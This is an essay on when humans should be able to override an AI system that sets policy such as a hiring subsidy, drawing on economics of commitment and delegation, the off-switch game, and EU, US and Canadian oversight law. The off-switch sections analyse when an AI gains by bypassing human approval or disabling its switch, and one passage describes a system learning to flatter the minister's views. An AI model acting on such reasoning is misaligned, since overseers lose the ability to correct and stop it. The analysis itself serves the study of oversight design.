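If a policy could do permanent harm, supervisors have a reason to be careful before it starts. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be less willing to take an irreversible step, such as developing a natural area that nobody could later restore, than the expected benefit suggests. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, using methods from the pricing of financial options. The extra benefit of keeping a choice open is called *option value*.

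Suppose a new employment programme costs €100 million, which the ministry can't recover. The programme is equally likely to bring benefits of €200 million or €20 million. Starting now has an expected value of

$$0.5 \times 200 + 0.5 \times 20 - 100 = 10 \text{ million euros}.$$

Now suppose the ministry will know after a year which case it faces, but the delay reduces the larger benefit to €180 million. It would then start only in the good case, so waiting has an expected value of $0.5 \times (180-100) = 40$ million euros. Starting now also has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth €30 million more.

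The advantage of waiting disappears if the ministry can reverse the programme cheaply. If it could stop after a year in the bad case and recover €80 million, it would lose only €20 million, and the expected value of starting now would rise to €40 million, the same as waiting. A ministry that designs a policy so that it can recover most of the cost therefore has less reason to delay it.

Waiting is also pointless if the ministry learns nothing new in the meantime. A silent trial of an AI system can't show how employers would respond to its rates, so the ministry may have to start on a small scale to find out. Delay can also have irreversible effects. If unemployed workers lose skills during the year, the benefit of acting may shrink. In the example, the ministry should start immediately if delay would reduce the larger benefit by more than €80 million.

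### Brainard's case for smaller steps

A ministry that has decided to act still has to choose how far to go. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that when policymakers are unsure how strongly their instrument works, they should usually move it less than they would if they were certain. Let $r$ be the change in the subsidy rate and $y^*$ the desired rise in employment. If each percentage point of subsidy raises employment by $b$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected squared miss is

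$$(br - y^*)^2 + \sigma^2 r^2,$$

and the step that makes it smallest is

$$r = \frac{b\,y^*}{b^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the ministry wants to raise employment by 1 percentage point, and each point of subsidy adds 0.05 points on average. If it were certain of that effect, it would raise the subsidy by 20 points. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.025, the best increase is 16 points, and if the standard deviation is 0.05, it is 10. A larger increase gets closer to the aim on average, but it also magnifies any error about the effect.

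The result depends on what the uncertainty is about. If the ministry doubts its employment forecast but knows how the subsidy works, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, Brainard's reasoning gives no grounds for a smaller step. The formula also treats doing too little as no worse than doing too much by the same amount, which can be badly wrong in an emergency. The Dutch central bank, for example, estimated that smaller steps in 2022 would have prolonged high inflation.

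Small steps also take longer to evaluate because their effects are harder to detect, so a cautious ministry may spend years unsure whether its caution was justified. It can partly avoid this by making the full change in some randomly chosen areas and leaving the others as they are. This limits how many people a mistake can hurt without shrinking the effect the ministry needs to detect.

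## When does a power to override improve results?

Changing policy in small steps limits the damage from a bad policy, and an override can prevent that damage altogether. But whoever holds the override can also reject good recommendations. The prospect of a minister stepping in may also change how employers, and possibly the AI system itself, behave.

### What one review is worth

The average value of reviewing a recommendation, compared with accepting it automatically, is

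$$p\,h\,L-(1-p)\,f\,K-c.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, $h$ is the reviewer's hit rate and $f$ is her false-alarm rate. $L$ is the loss she avoids by rejecting a wrong recommendation, $K$ is the cost of rejecting a sound one, and $c$ is the cost of the review.

In an invented example, 5% of the system's proposals are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of those, and she rejects 10% of the sound ones. Stopping a bad proposal saves €100 million, and stopping a good one costs €20 million. In millions of euros, the review is worth

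$$0.05\times0.6\times100-0.95\times0.1\times20-c=1.1-c.$$

If her hit rate falls to 30%, the value is $-0.4-c$, so the ministry would lose money even if she worked for free. A reviewer who approves everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, so the value is $-c$. The ministry then loses only her salary, which is less than it loses with a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors and rejects 10% of the sound proposals.

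Leaving aside the cost of the review, it helps only if

$$\frac{h}{f}>\frac{(1-p)\,K}{p\,L}.$$

With the original figures, her hit rate must be at least 3.8 times her false-alarm rate for her reviews to improve results, and it is six times as high. If the supplier improves the system until only 2% of proposals are wrong, the required ratio rises to 9.8, and the same reviewer does more harm than good. The ministry should still keep her if the remaining errors are much larger. If each error caused a loss of €500 million, her reviews would be worth about €4 million each.

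$L$ also depends on the fallback policy. If a wrong proposal would cost €100 million but the fallback rate would cost €70 million in that quarter, rejecting the proposal saves only €30 million.

### Why a sensible override can backfire

The formula evaluates one recommendation at a time and assumes that employers behave the same whether or not anyone can override it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed why this assumption can lead to worse results. The problem is *time inconsistency*, which arises when the best plan to announce is no longer the best plan to carry out once people have acted on it.

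One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better choice. Builders know this in advance, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Each decision is reasonable when the government makes it, but a law against building would have given a better result.

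A minister can create the same problem with the hiring subsidy. If the minister overrides the AI system to raise the rate whenever spring hiring is weak, employers will learn to delay hiring until the increase, just as they would if the system raised the rate itself. The minister's power to override then weakens hiring each spring, even if each override passes the net-value test when it is made.

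The best-known case is inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. Once workers and firms have agreed on wages, a little extra inflation creates jobs. But they expect the policymaker to create that inflation and agree on higher wages from the start, so the country gets more inflation and no extra jobs. This happens even though Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers know exactly how their actions work and share society's aims.

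Economists disagree about how much commitment matters. In Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues' *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, a central bank that can't commit causes a large loss of welfare compared with one that follows an inflation target. Lengwiler and Orphanides (1999), in *Optimal Discretion*, drop the assumption that stable prices and full employment fundamentally conflict, and find that a strict rule is best only in certain circumstances. Both results depend on how the researchers modeled the economy.

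### Lohmann's costly override

One remedy for time inconsistency is to give the decision to someone less tempted. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but such a banker does too little in a recession. Susanne Lohmann's 1992 paper *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* modifies the proposal by letting the government dismiss the banker, but only at a cost.

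A simplified version shows how this works. Let $\pi$ be inflation, measured from its ideal rate, and $\pi^e$ the inflation that people expected when they agreed on wages. Output, as a percentage above or below its normal level, is

$$y=\pi-\pi^e+z,$$

where $z$ is a shock that nobody foresaw. It is zero in 90% of years, −10 in the 5% of years with a slump, and +10 in the 5% with a boom. The government's loss is

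$$\pi^2+(y-2)^2.$$

The 2 means that the government wants output to be 2% above normal, which creates the temptation. In this version, the central bank cares only about inflation, whereas Lohmann's banker also gives some weight to output.

After people have fixed wages and the shock has arrived, the government's preferred inflation rate is

$$\pi_G=\frac{\pi^e+2-z}{2}.$$

If the bank chooses a rate $\pi$ other than $\pi_G$, the government's loss rises by $2(\pi-\pi_G)^2$. The government overrides the bank when this extra loss is larger than $k$, the loss that overriding itself causes. The bank knows this, so it stays just close enough to $\pi_G$ to avoid an override.

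With $k=2$, "close enough" means within one percentage point. In a slump, the government wants inflation of 6.1%, since unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and saves jobs. The bank prefers zero, but it allows 5.1%. In a normal year, the government wants 1.1%, and the bank allows 0.1%.

| Cost of overriding | Inflation in a normal year | Inflation in a slump | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
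| 0 | 2.0% | 7.0% | 13.0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 9.4 |
| 8 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 10.0 |
| Prohibitive | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0 |

When the government can override the bank without penalty, the bank has no effect on the outcome. Inflation averages 2%, as people expect, with no gain in average output. When the penalty is high enough to rule out overriding, inflation is always at its ideal rate, but the bank does nothing about a slump. The best penalty in this example is about 2. It gives a loss of 9.4, close to the 9.0 that the government could achieve at best if it could make a binding promise for every possible shock.

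The bank yields mainly after large shocks because the government's extra loss grows with the square of the disagreement. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* likewise describes the bank in Lohmann's model as responding proportionately more to large disturbances than to small ones.

If large shocks never happened, the government would have little reason to keep the power. When shocks are half the size, the average loss is 6.5 if overriding is effectively ruled out and about 9.3 if the government can override freely. *Optimal commitment in an open economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) similarly finds that a central bank should be more independent when productivity shocks vary less.

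The government in this model never overrides the bank, but its power to do so changes policy in every slump. A supervisor who has never used an override may therefore still be influencing the results.

### Where the cost comes from

A government that creates an independent body can usually abolish it too, so something has to deter the government from interfering. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that this deterrent is an *audience cost*, the political damage a government suffers when observers see it break a commitment. Voters may punish it at the next election, and investors may move their money abroad.

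Voters notice when a government fires its central banker, but unlike specialists, most can't judge whether a technical deviation was justified. Germany's central bank announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. According to Lohmann, its reputation didn't suffer, because it explained each miss to experts who understood the reasons.

A penalty for overriding the system works better if people waive it in a real emergency than if it is fixed. For the hiring subsidy, employers' associations and trade unions could take the experts' role if the ministry published the rate the system proposed, the rate the minister chose and the reason for the difference. But these groups have their own interests, so they may excuse any override that raises the subsidy.

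Governments may also avoid commitments that would be too damaging to break. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) gives this as a key reason policymakers hold back from firm exchange-rate promises. A ministry told it could never override an AI system might reasonably refuse to use one.

### Setting limits in advance

The ministry could also restrict the system's choices beforehand instead of rejecting them one by one. Economists have studied this kind of delegation since the late 1970s, when Bengt Holmström analysed how someone in charge should delegate a decision to a person who knows more but wants something slightly different. In his analysis, the person in charge can't pay for good behaviour and can only decide which choices to allow.

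In a version for the hiring subsidy, the ideal rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on conditions that only the AI system can assess. The system always prefers a rate a fixed number of percentage points above the ideal, perhaps because its training rewarded job creation and ignored part of the subsidy's cost. The ministry knows the size of this bias but not the ideal rate. The ministry sets a cap, and the system chooses its preferred rate or the cap, whichever is lower.

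| System's bias | Best cap | Average squared error with the cap | Average squared error without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 46% | 14 | 16 |
| 10 points | 40% | 67 | 100 |
| 15 points | 35% | 113 | 225 |
| 20 points | 30% | 133 | 400 |

The best cap equals the average ideal rate in the situations where the cap applies. With a bias of 4 points, a cap of 46% applies when the ideal rate is between 42% and 50%, and the average of that range is 46%. The best cap falls as the bias grows. With a bias of 20 points, the system would choose 30% or more in every situation, so a 30% cap amounts to a fixed rate of 30% and the ministry gains nothing by using the system.

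More general models give similar results. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions under which it is best to allow every choice within a single range, and show that these conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, apply the idea to a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public but faces time inconsistency. Their solution is a legal cap on inflation. The worse the time inconsistency relative to the value of the bank's private knowledge, the less freedom the bank should have, and in the extreme case it should have none.

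A simple cap can do badly if the bias changes with the circumstances. A system that asks for too much in a boom and too little in a slump needs a different limit for each. The best arrangement may then be very complicated, and *Algorithmic Delegation* finds that it can be hard to compute. The paper also shows that simple arrangements come close to the best one under fairly weak assumptions, so a ministry may not lose much by choosing a rule people can understand.

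A cap needs no reviewer, but officials have to choose it before they know what will happen, so it may block the right rate in an unusually deep slump. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, therefore favour combining discretion for rare shocks with a simple rule that outsiders can check, if time inconsistency is serious and waiting to learn from such shocks would be harmful.

### When the delegate is an AI system

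These models describe delegation to people, and several of their assumptions are doubtful for an AI system. The cap in the example works because the ministry knows which way the system is biased and by how much. A language model's preferences can vary with the prompt and the version. If the ministry doesn't know the direction of the bias, it needs a floor as well as a cap, and both may need to change when the supplier updates the model.

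The cap in the example also assumes that the system can assess conditions correctly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats accuracy as a separate factor in whether to delegate, alongside how closely the system's values match those of the people in charge and which actions are available to it. The paper concludes that trusting a system with any problem that might arise requires values that match almost perfectly and complete confidence in its accuracy. Delegating a specific task can make sense even if the values differ a good deal. This supports using a system for subsidy rates without letting it redesign labour policy.

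Kleiner notes in *Optimal delegation* that research on delegation has mostly considered a single decision on a single scale, such as one rate. But an AI system might choose the subsidy rate, the list of eligible employers and the payment date together. If the ministry caps only the rate, a system that favours spending can still raise spending by making more employers eligible.

Lohmann's model is also weak here because it assumes a central banker who makes partial concessions to keep control. An AI system that proposes a rate each quarter has no such motive unless its training created one. If developers reward it when officials accept its proposals, it may learn to propose whatever the minister is likely to approve. Overrides would become rare, as in Lohmann's model, but the ministry would get advice that repeats the minister's own opinion.

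Finally, Rogoff's remedy depends on people knowing whom the government has appointed. Workers and firms expect low inflation because the banker's views are public. Employers can't judge a model the same way if they have never seen it and the ministry may replace it next year. A published cap or fallback rule gives them something more definite to rely on.

### Would the system let people stop it?

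The discussion so far has assumed that the AI system cannot interfere with an override. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what a system would do if it could. In the paper's model, a program's goal is to achieve what a person wants, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the program off.

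Acting is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth nothing. The program's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\,a(U)\,U\,]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average according to the program's beliefs, and $a(U)$ is the chance that the person approves an action worth $U$.

Suppose the program estimates that its proposed subsidy rate has a 70% chance of gaining €10 million and a 30% chance of losing €10 million. Acting at once is worth €4 million on average. A person who always judges correctly would approve the rate only when it would gain money, so waiting for that person's decision is worth €7 million on average. $\Delta$ is therefore €3 million, and the program does better by letting the person stop it.

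If the person is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, whether the rate is good or bad, the gain falls to

$$\Delta=3-10e.$$

The gain disappears when the person is wrong 30% of the time. If the program gave its rate a 90% chance of being right, the gain would disappear when the person was wrong 10% of the time. In this example, the program should wait only if the person's chance of being wrong is lower than the program's estimate of its own.

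This is the earlier net-value formula without the cost of review, calculated by the program. The reviewer with a hit rate of 60% was worth €1.1 million per proposal, so a program with the same information would wait for her. At a hit rate of 30%, it would do better to act without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would not make the journey safer.

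They also solve a more general case, in which the program's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[a'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

$\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the person overrules the program's best guess, and $a'(U)$ measures how much more likely the person is to approve an action when it is worth slightly more. Greater uncertainty tends to raise the gain from waiting. But if approval doesn't depend on an action's value, as with rubber-stamping or random refusals, the first term is zero and waiting can't help.

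Designers can't solve the problem just by making the program as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the conflict between usefulness and willingness to wait gets worse as the program has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their program can learn about the person's aims only from the person's decision. A program with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more and then decide.

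Most systems in economic policy don't have this kind of uncertainty about their objectives. The AI Economist's planner maximises equality times productivity, and its design leaves no room for that to be the wrong aim. In the off-switch game, a program that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide, and does worse if the person ever makes the wrong choice. The planner has no way to stop anyone from switching it off, though, because it can only set tax rates in a simulation.

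### What later studies changed

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the original assumption about how people make mistakes, and finds that the program's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and whatever mistakes people make. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results require human feedback to be free. In the net-value formula, this means $c=0$, which no ministry can achieve.

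*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) relaxes a more important assumption, that the person knows everything the program knows. In its example, a program helps someone delete files. The person knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and the program knows which one the deletion code works on. The four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
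|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the program always asks first, without saying which code it has, the person should approve only on the new system. The average payoff is then $(-1+5)/4=1$. They do better if the program runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, because the old code does little harm when it fails. The average payoff rises to $(3-1+5)/4=1.75$. So even when the program shares the person's aims and the person never makes a mistake, the program may do best by sometimes acting without permission.

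Garber and colleagues show that, in their model, giving the person more information can make the program defer less, though it never lowers the shared payoff. A ministry can take little reassurance from this because it can't reliably check that the system shares its aims. If the system doesn't, the proposals that bypass review may be the ones that most need it. The ministry can still require approval for every subsidy rate, though this will sometimes delay a good one.

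### How easy should overrides be?

The main argument for making overrides difficult is that they are open to political pressure. Lohmann describes research on governments that expand the money supply before elections to improve their chances. A minister who can freely raise the hiring subsidy has the same opportunity every election year. Legal independence may not prevent this. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) observe that recent episodes in Turkey and the United States suggest central bank independence is more fragile than people once believed.

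Frequent overrides also make a policy inconsistent. If one minister raises the rate and the next lowers it, employers can't plan, even if both ministers had good reasons. Officials also lose the chance to find out whether the system works, because few quarters would show the results of its decisions.

But no system can allow for every event, because nobody knows which events are possible, let alone how likely they are. Lohmann calls this *deep uncertainty*. When Germany reunified in 1990, its central bank set interest rates for German conditions, and countries that had tied their currencies to the mark ended up with rates that didn't suit them. A pandemic or a sudden wave of factory closures could make a subsidy system equally unsuitable. Officials may know this within days, long before it appears in the system's data, and an override that takes three months to approve would arrive too late.

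The democratic argument for a power to override applies even when supervisors have no better information than the AI system. Kydland and Prescott assume that society agrees on an aim, but voters may disagree about whether a subsidy should create many short-term jobs or fewer lasting ones. An elected government has the authority to decide this, which an AI system lacks. If the system were too difficult to override, one government could use it to bind its successors.

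Defenders of strict limits can reply that a new government should change the stated aim openly, through parliament, and leave the individual rates alone. I expect this to work for lasting disagreements about goals. It doesn't help in a sudden crisis, when the aim is still right but the system's rate no longer serves it.

The two sides are partly talking about different overrides. Political pressure usually pushes towards a more generous subsidy before an election. A minister who suspends the system and returns to a published fallback rate gains fewer votes than one who raises the subsidy to 45%. The ministry can therefore make it easy to suspend the system and hard to raise the subsidy. This fails if the fallback rate is more generous than the system's, because suspending the system would then be the easiest way to raise the subsidy.

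## What does the law require of human oversight?

A ministry can largely decide how easy its subsidy system should be to override, but the law sets minimum requirements for some uses of AI. Most of these laws protect individuals from wrong decisions about them, such as the refusal of a benefit or loan. As of late 2026, they barely cover an AI system that sets one tax rate or interest rate for everyone.

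### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act demands

The most detailed requirements are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. They apply to systems the Act classes as *high-risk*. Article 14 requires *providers*, the organisations that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

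| Required ability | What it could mean for a hiring subsidy |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that it has no data on a deep recession, and noticing if its proposals start to swing |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Asking whether 32% seems right only because the software proposed it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Reading the 32% together with the uncertainty around it |
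| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Setting a different rate |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switching to the fallback rate without interrupting payments |

The Act requires these abilities only as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate". Reversing an output also achieves much less than reversing its effects.

The purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Even if it applied to the hiring subsidy, a subsidy rate that left employment half a percentage point below target would probably not count as harm to any of these.

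A separate article requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a reviewer can spot errors and still be powerless, as the acting chair was in the humanities-grants case.

The AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't give an overworked official more time.

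Compliance will also be hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to requirements like effective oversight. An inspector can press a stop button to see whether it works, but can't easily observe whether a reviewer is thinking critically.

### Which economic uses are high-risk?

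Except for AI in certain regulated products, a system is high-risk only if its use is listed in *Annex III* of the Act. The list includes deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and scoring their creditworthiness, but not setting a tax or interest rate or drafting a regulation.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the Annex III list. A Commission web page gives further examples.

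| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending whether a person gets unemployment benefit | Yes | It evaluates a person's eligibility |
| Flagging sickness-benefit claims for investigation | Yes | A flag can delay or block a payment |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness for a mortgage | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Assessing companies' claims for reimbursement of costs | No | The entry covers only claims by individuals |
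| Deciding on tax remission | No | It isn't a benefit or service as such |
| Administering customs duties | No | It is administrative work, not law enforcement |
| Setting a tax rate or an interest rate | No | Annex III has no entry for it |

The ministry's system for setting the subsidy rate would therefore not be high-risk. A system that decided which companies could claim the subsidy would probably also fall outside the list. But a system that decided which workers were eligible could be high-risk, because the draft includes employment and training services among essential public services.

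In one of the Commission's education examples, an AI system that policymakers use to analyse trends in how far students get in school is not high-risk, because nobody uses its output to make decisions about individual students. By the same reasoning, a model that forecasts unemployment for a finance ministry would be outside the rules for high-risk systems, even if the whole budget depended on it.

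These distinctions can produce odd results. A government could support a poor household with a monthly benefit or with tax relief. If an AI system decided who qualified, the high-risk rules would cover the benefit but apparently not the tax relief, even though a mistake could cost the household the same amount.

The guidelines may also change. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 for a consultation that ran until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

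General-purpose chatbots can become high-risk through the way people use or sell them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a ministry that adapts such a system for a high-risk purpose, such as assessing benefit claims, can take on a provider's duties. A provider also can't avoid the rules by excluding such uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them.

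The Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. Robodebt only divided annual income by the number of fortnights, so a European copy of it would probably fall outside the Act, even though reclaiming benefits is one of the uses listed in Annex III.

The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but only in areas that the annex already covers, such as employment or essential services. Adding monetary or tax policy would probably require new legislation.

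### Dates after the Omnibus

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, follow on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, because the new dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

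Systems in use before the rules apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Under the Commission's draft, however, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older high-risk systems comply.

A disclosure duty that already applies may affect economic policy sooner. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to disclose when they publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest, including economic ones, according to Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules*. Exceptions include text that a person has reviewed. A ministry that publishes an AI-written case for a new tax therefore has a reason to claim that an official reviewed it, however little the official did. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines of November 2026 often make compliance depend on whether someone exercised real control, so a quick signature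 may not be enough.

### When a human decision is in effect automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers simple software as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

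In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had little protection, because SCHUFA would not have been responsible for the decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

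The Commission applies similar reasoning in its draft guidelines on the AI Act. In one example, a ride-hailing platform formally has human oversight, but in practice an algorithm determines drivers' pay and appeals rarely change anything. The Commission classes the system as high-risk.

The court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The override rate can't be used to tell whether a lender does, since a careful reviewer and an idle one can have the same rate. An agency that wants to show that people really make its decisions would need better evidence, such as reviewers' results on planted errors or notes of facts they checked themselves.

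Article 22 of the GDPR could have applied to a scheme like Australia's Robodebt in Europe, because each debt resulted from a decision about a particular person. It doesn't apply to setting an interest rate, even though the rate may affect that person's mortgage more than a credit score does. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so its limits may change.

### US rules for agencies and for regulations

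In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how they may use AI. Its April 2025 memo M-25-21 defines AI as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Decisions on federal benefits and loans are typical examples.

Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and assess its likely impact. It then has to monitor the system, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements and were supposed to stop using any system that fell short, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing.

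It's unclear how far the memo covers AI that drafts regulations. A rule on gas pipelines affects people's safety, but an agency could argue that the principal basis for the rule was its officials' judgement, not Gemini's draft. The memo is also easy to replace, because OMB doesn't need a vote in Congress to change it. It superseded a memo that the Biden administration issued only about a year earlier.

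Courts provide a more durable check. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its final decision. Anyone with standing to sue can then ask a court to strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious". *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) summarises the Supreme Court's test. A rule can fail if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible.

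An AI-drafted rule could fail this test by, for example, citing a study that doesn't exist. It could also fail if the agency mishandles public comments. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment. If the software files a serious objection under general complaints, the department may never answer it, and a court could then strike down an otherwise sensible rule.

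A harder question is whether an agency may rubber-stamp an AI draft that contains no obvious errors. Ascher argues that officials must independently confirm the reasoning, because the law requires the agency itself to consider the relevant factors and defend any model it relies on. He quotes a 1981 ruling on air-pollution limits for power plants, in which a court faced a version of this problem and insisted that responsibility for a policy decision stays "with the agency rather than the computer".

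Ascher works for an advocacy group and describes his argument as untested. A court might well uphold a rule if its published reasons are sound, even if AI wrote them. Challengers would also have to find out that AI wrote the text.

Judicial review covers AI-drafted regulations that Annex III leaves out, but it also has gaps. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to Congress, which sets income-tax rates by statute. Courts have also been very reluctant to examine monetary policy. In 1929 a federal appeals court said that judicial review of a central bank's discount rates and market operations would be an unthinkable burden on the banking system. If the Fed let an AI system choose its interest rate, a court would be unlikely to decide whether the choice was reasonable.

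### Canada's graded system

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. Before using a system, a federal department fills in a questionnaire that assigns it to one of four levels, based on its possible effects on people's rights and health and on the economic interests of people and businesses. The levels range from 1, for decisions with little impact and brief, reversible effects, to 4, for decisions with very high impact and irreversible effects.

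Under Canada's directive as it stood in 2021, the system could decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels. At the two higher levels, people had to intervene at specific points and a person had to make the final decision. Canada has since revised the directive.

Reversibility is a sensible criterion for economic decisions. The department can correct a system's error if it wrongly delays a small payment by a week, but if it wrongly closes a firm's only source of credit, the firm may fail before the department corrects the error. But the directive covers administrative decisions in particular cases, so it could apply to an employer's subsidy claim but not to the subsidy rate.

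When a mistake would do the most harm, the grading's main extra protection is a human decision, which helps only if the person can recognise the mistake.

### Green's and Walter's objections

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world, including 23 laws or bills, that require or recommend human oversight. He found that the documents rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and that research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies require of them.

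He thinks this can be worse than having no oversight rule. A legislator who might have rejected a flawed system may approve it because a human will check its decisions. When the system makes an error, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency would publish this justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights.

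*Human oversight done right* (Walter, 2023) made a similar proposal while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It proposed that Article 14 acknowledge that people often struggle to judge algorithmic recommendations. It also proposed testing whether human oversight prevents harm in each high-risk application, and giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions. The final Article 14 mentions automation bias but does not require such testing.

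Green's description of the evidence is somewhat too bleak. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected some of their software's errors, and a minority of bail judges did better than the algorithm. But this variation strengthens the case for testing, because nobody can tell from a job description whether an agency's reviewers will catch errors.

The earlier formula for the value of a review can be used to set a pass mark for the test. With the invented figures used there, a reviewer helps only if her hit rate is at least 3.8 times her false-alarm rate. Suppose she sees 100 proposals with planted errors and 300 sound ones, and rejects 60 of the flawed proposals and 30 of the sound ones. Her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 10%, a ratio of 6. She would pass because the 95% confidence interval, about 4.1 to 8.7, is entirely above 3.8. If she had rejected 60 of the sound proposals,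 the ratio would be 3 and she would fail.

If Green's standard required proof that officials can recognise a wrong forecast of employers' behaviour, though, the ministry could probably never meet it for the quarterly subsidy rate. The ministry would then have to give up the system or admit that the protection comes from limits on the rate and a working fallback, not from the official who reads the proposals.

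### The case for keeping the mandates

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission called human oversight, along with other safeguards, "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. The final Act also sets requirements for accuracy, data and risk management, so it doesn't rely on human oversight alone.

Supporters can also argue that individual decisions call for human judgement even when an algorithm is more accurate on average, a view Green himself describes. A fixed rule can't respond to circumstances its designers didn't foresee, and people may find it unfair if nobody considers their situation.

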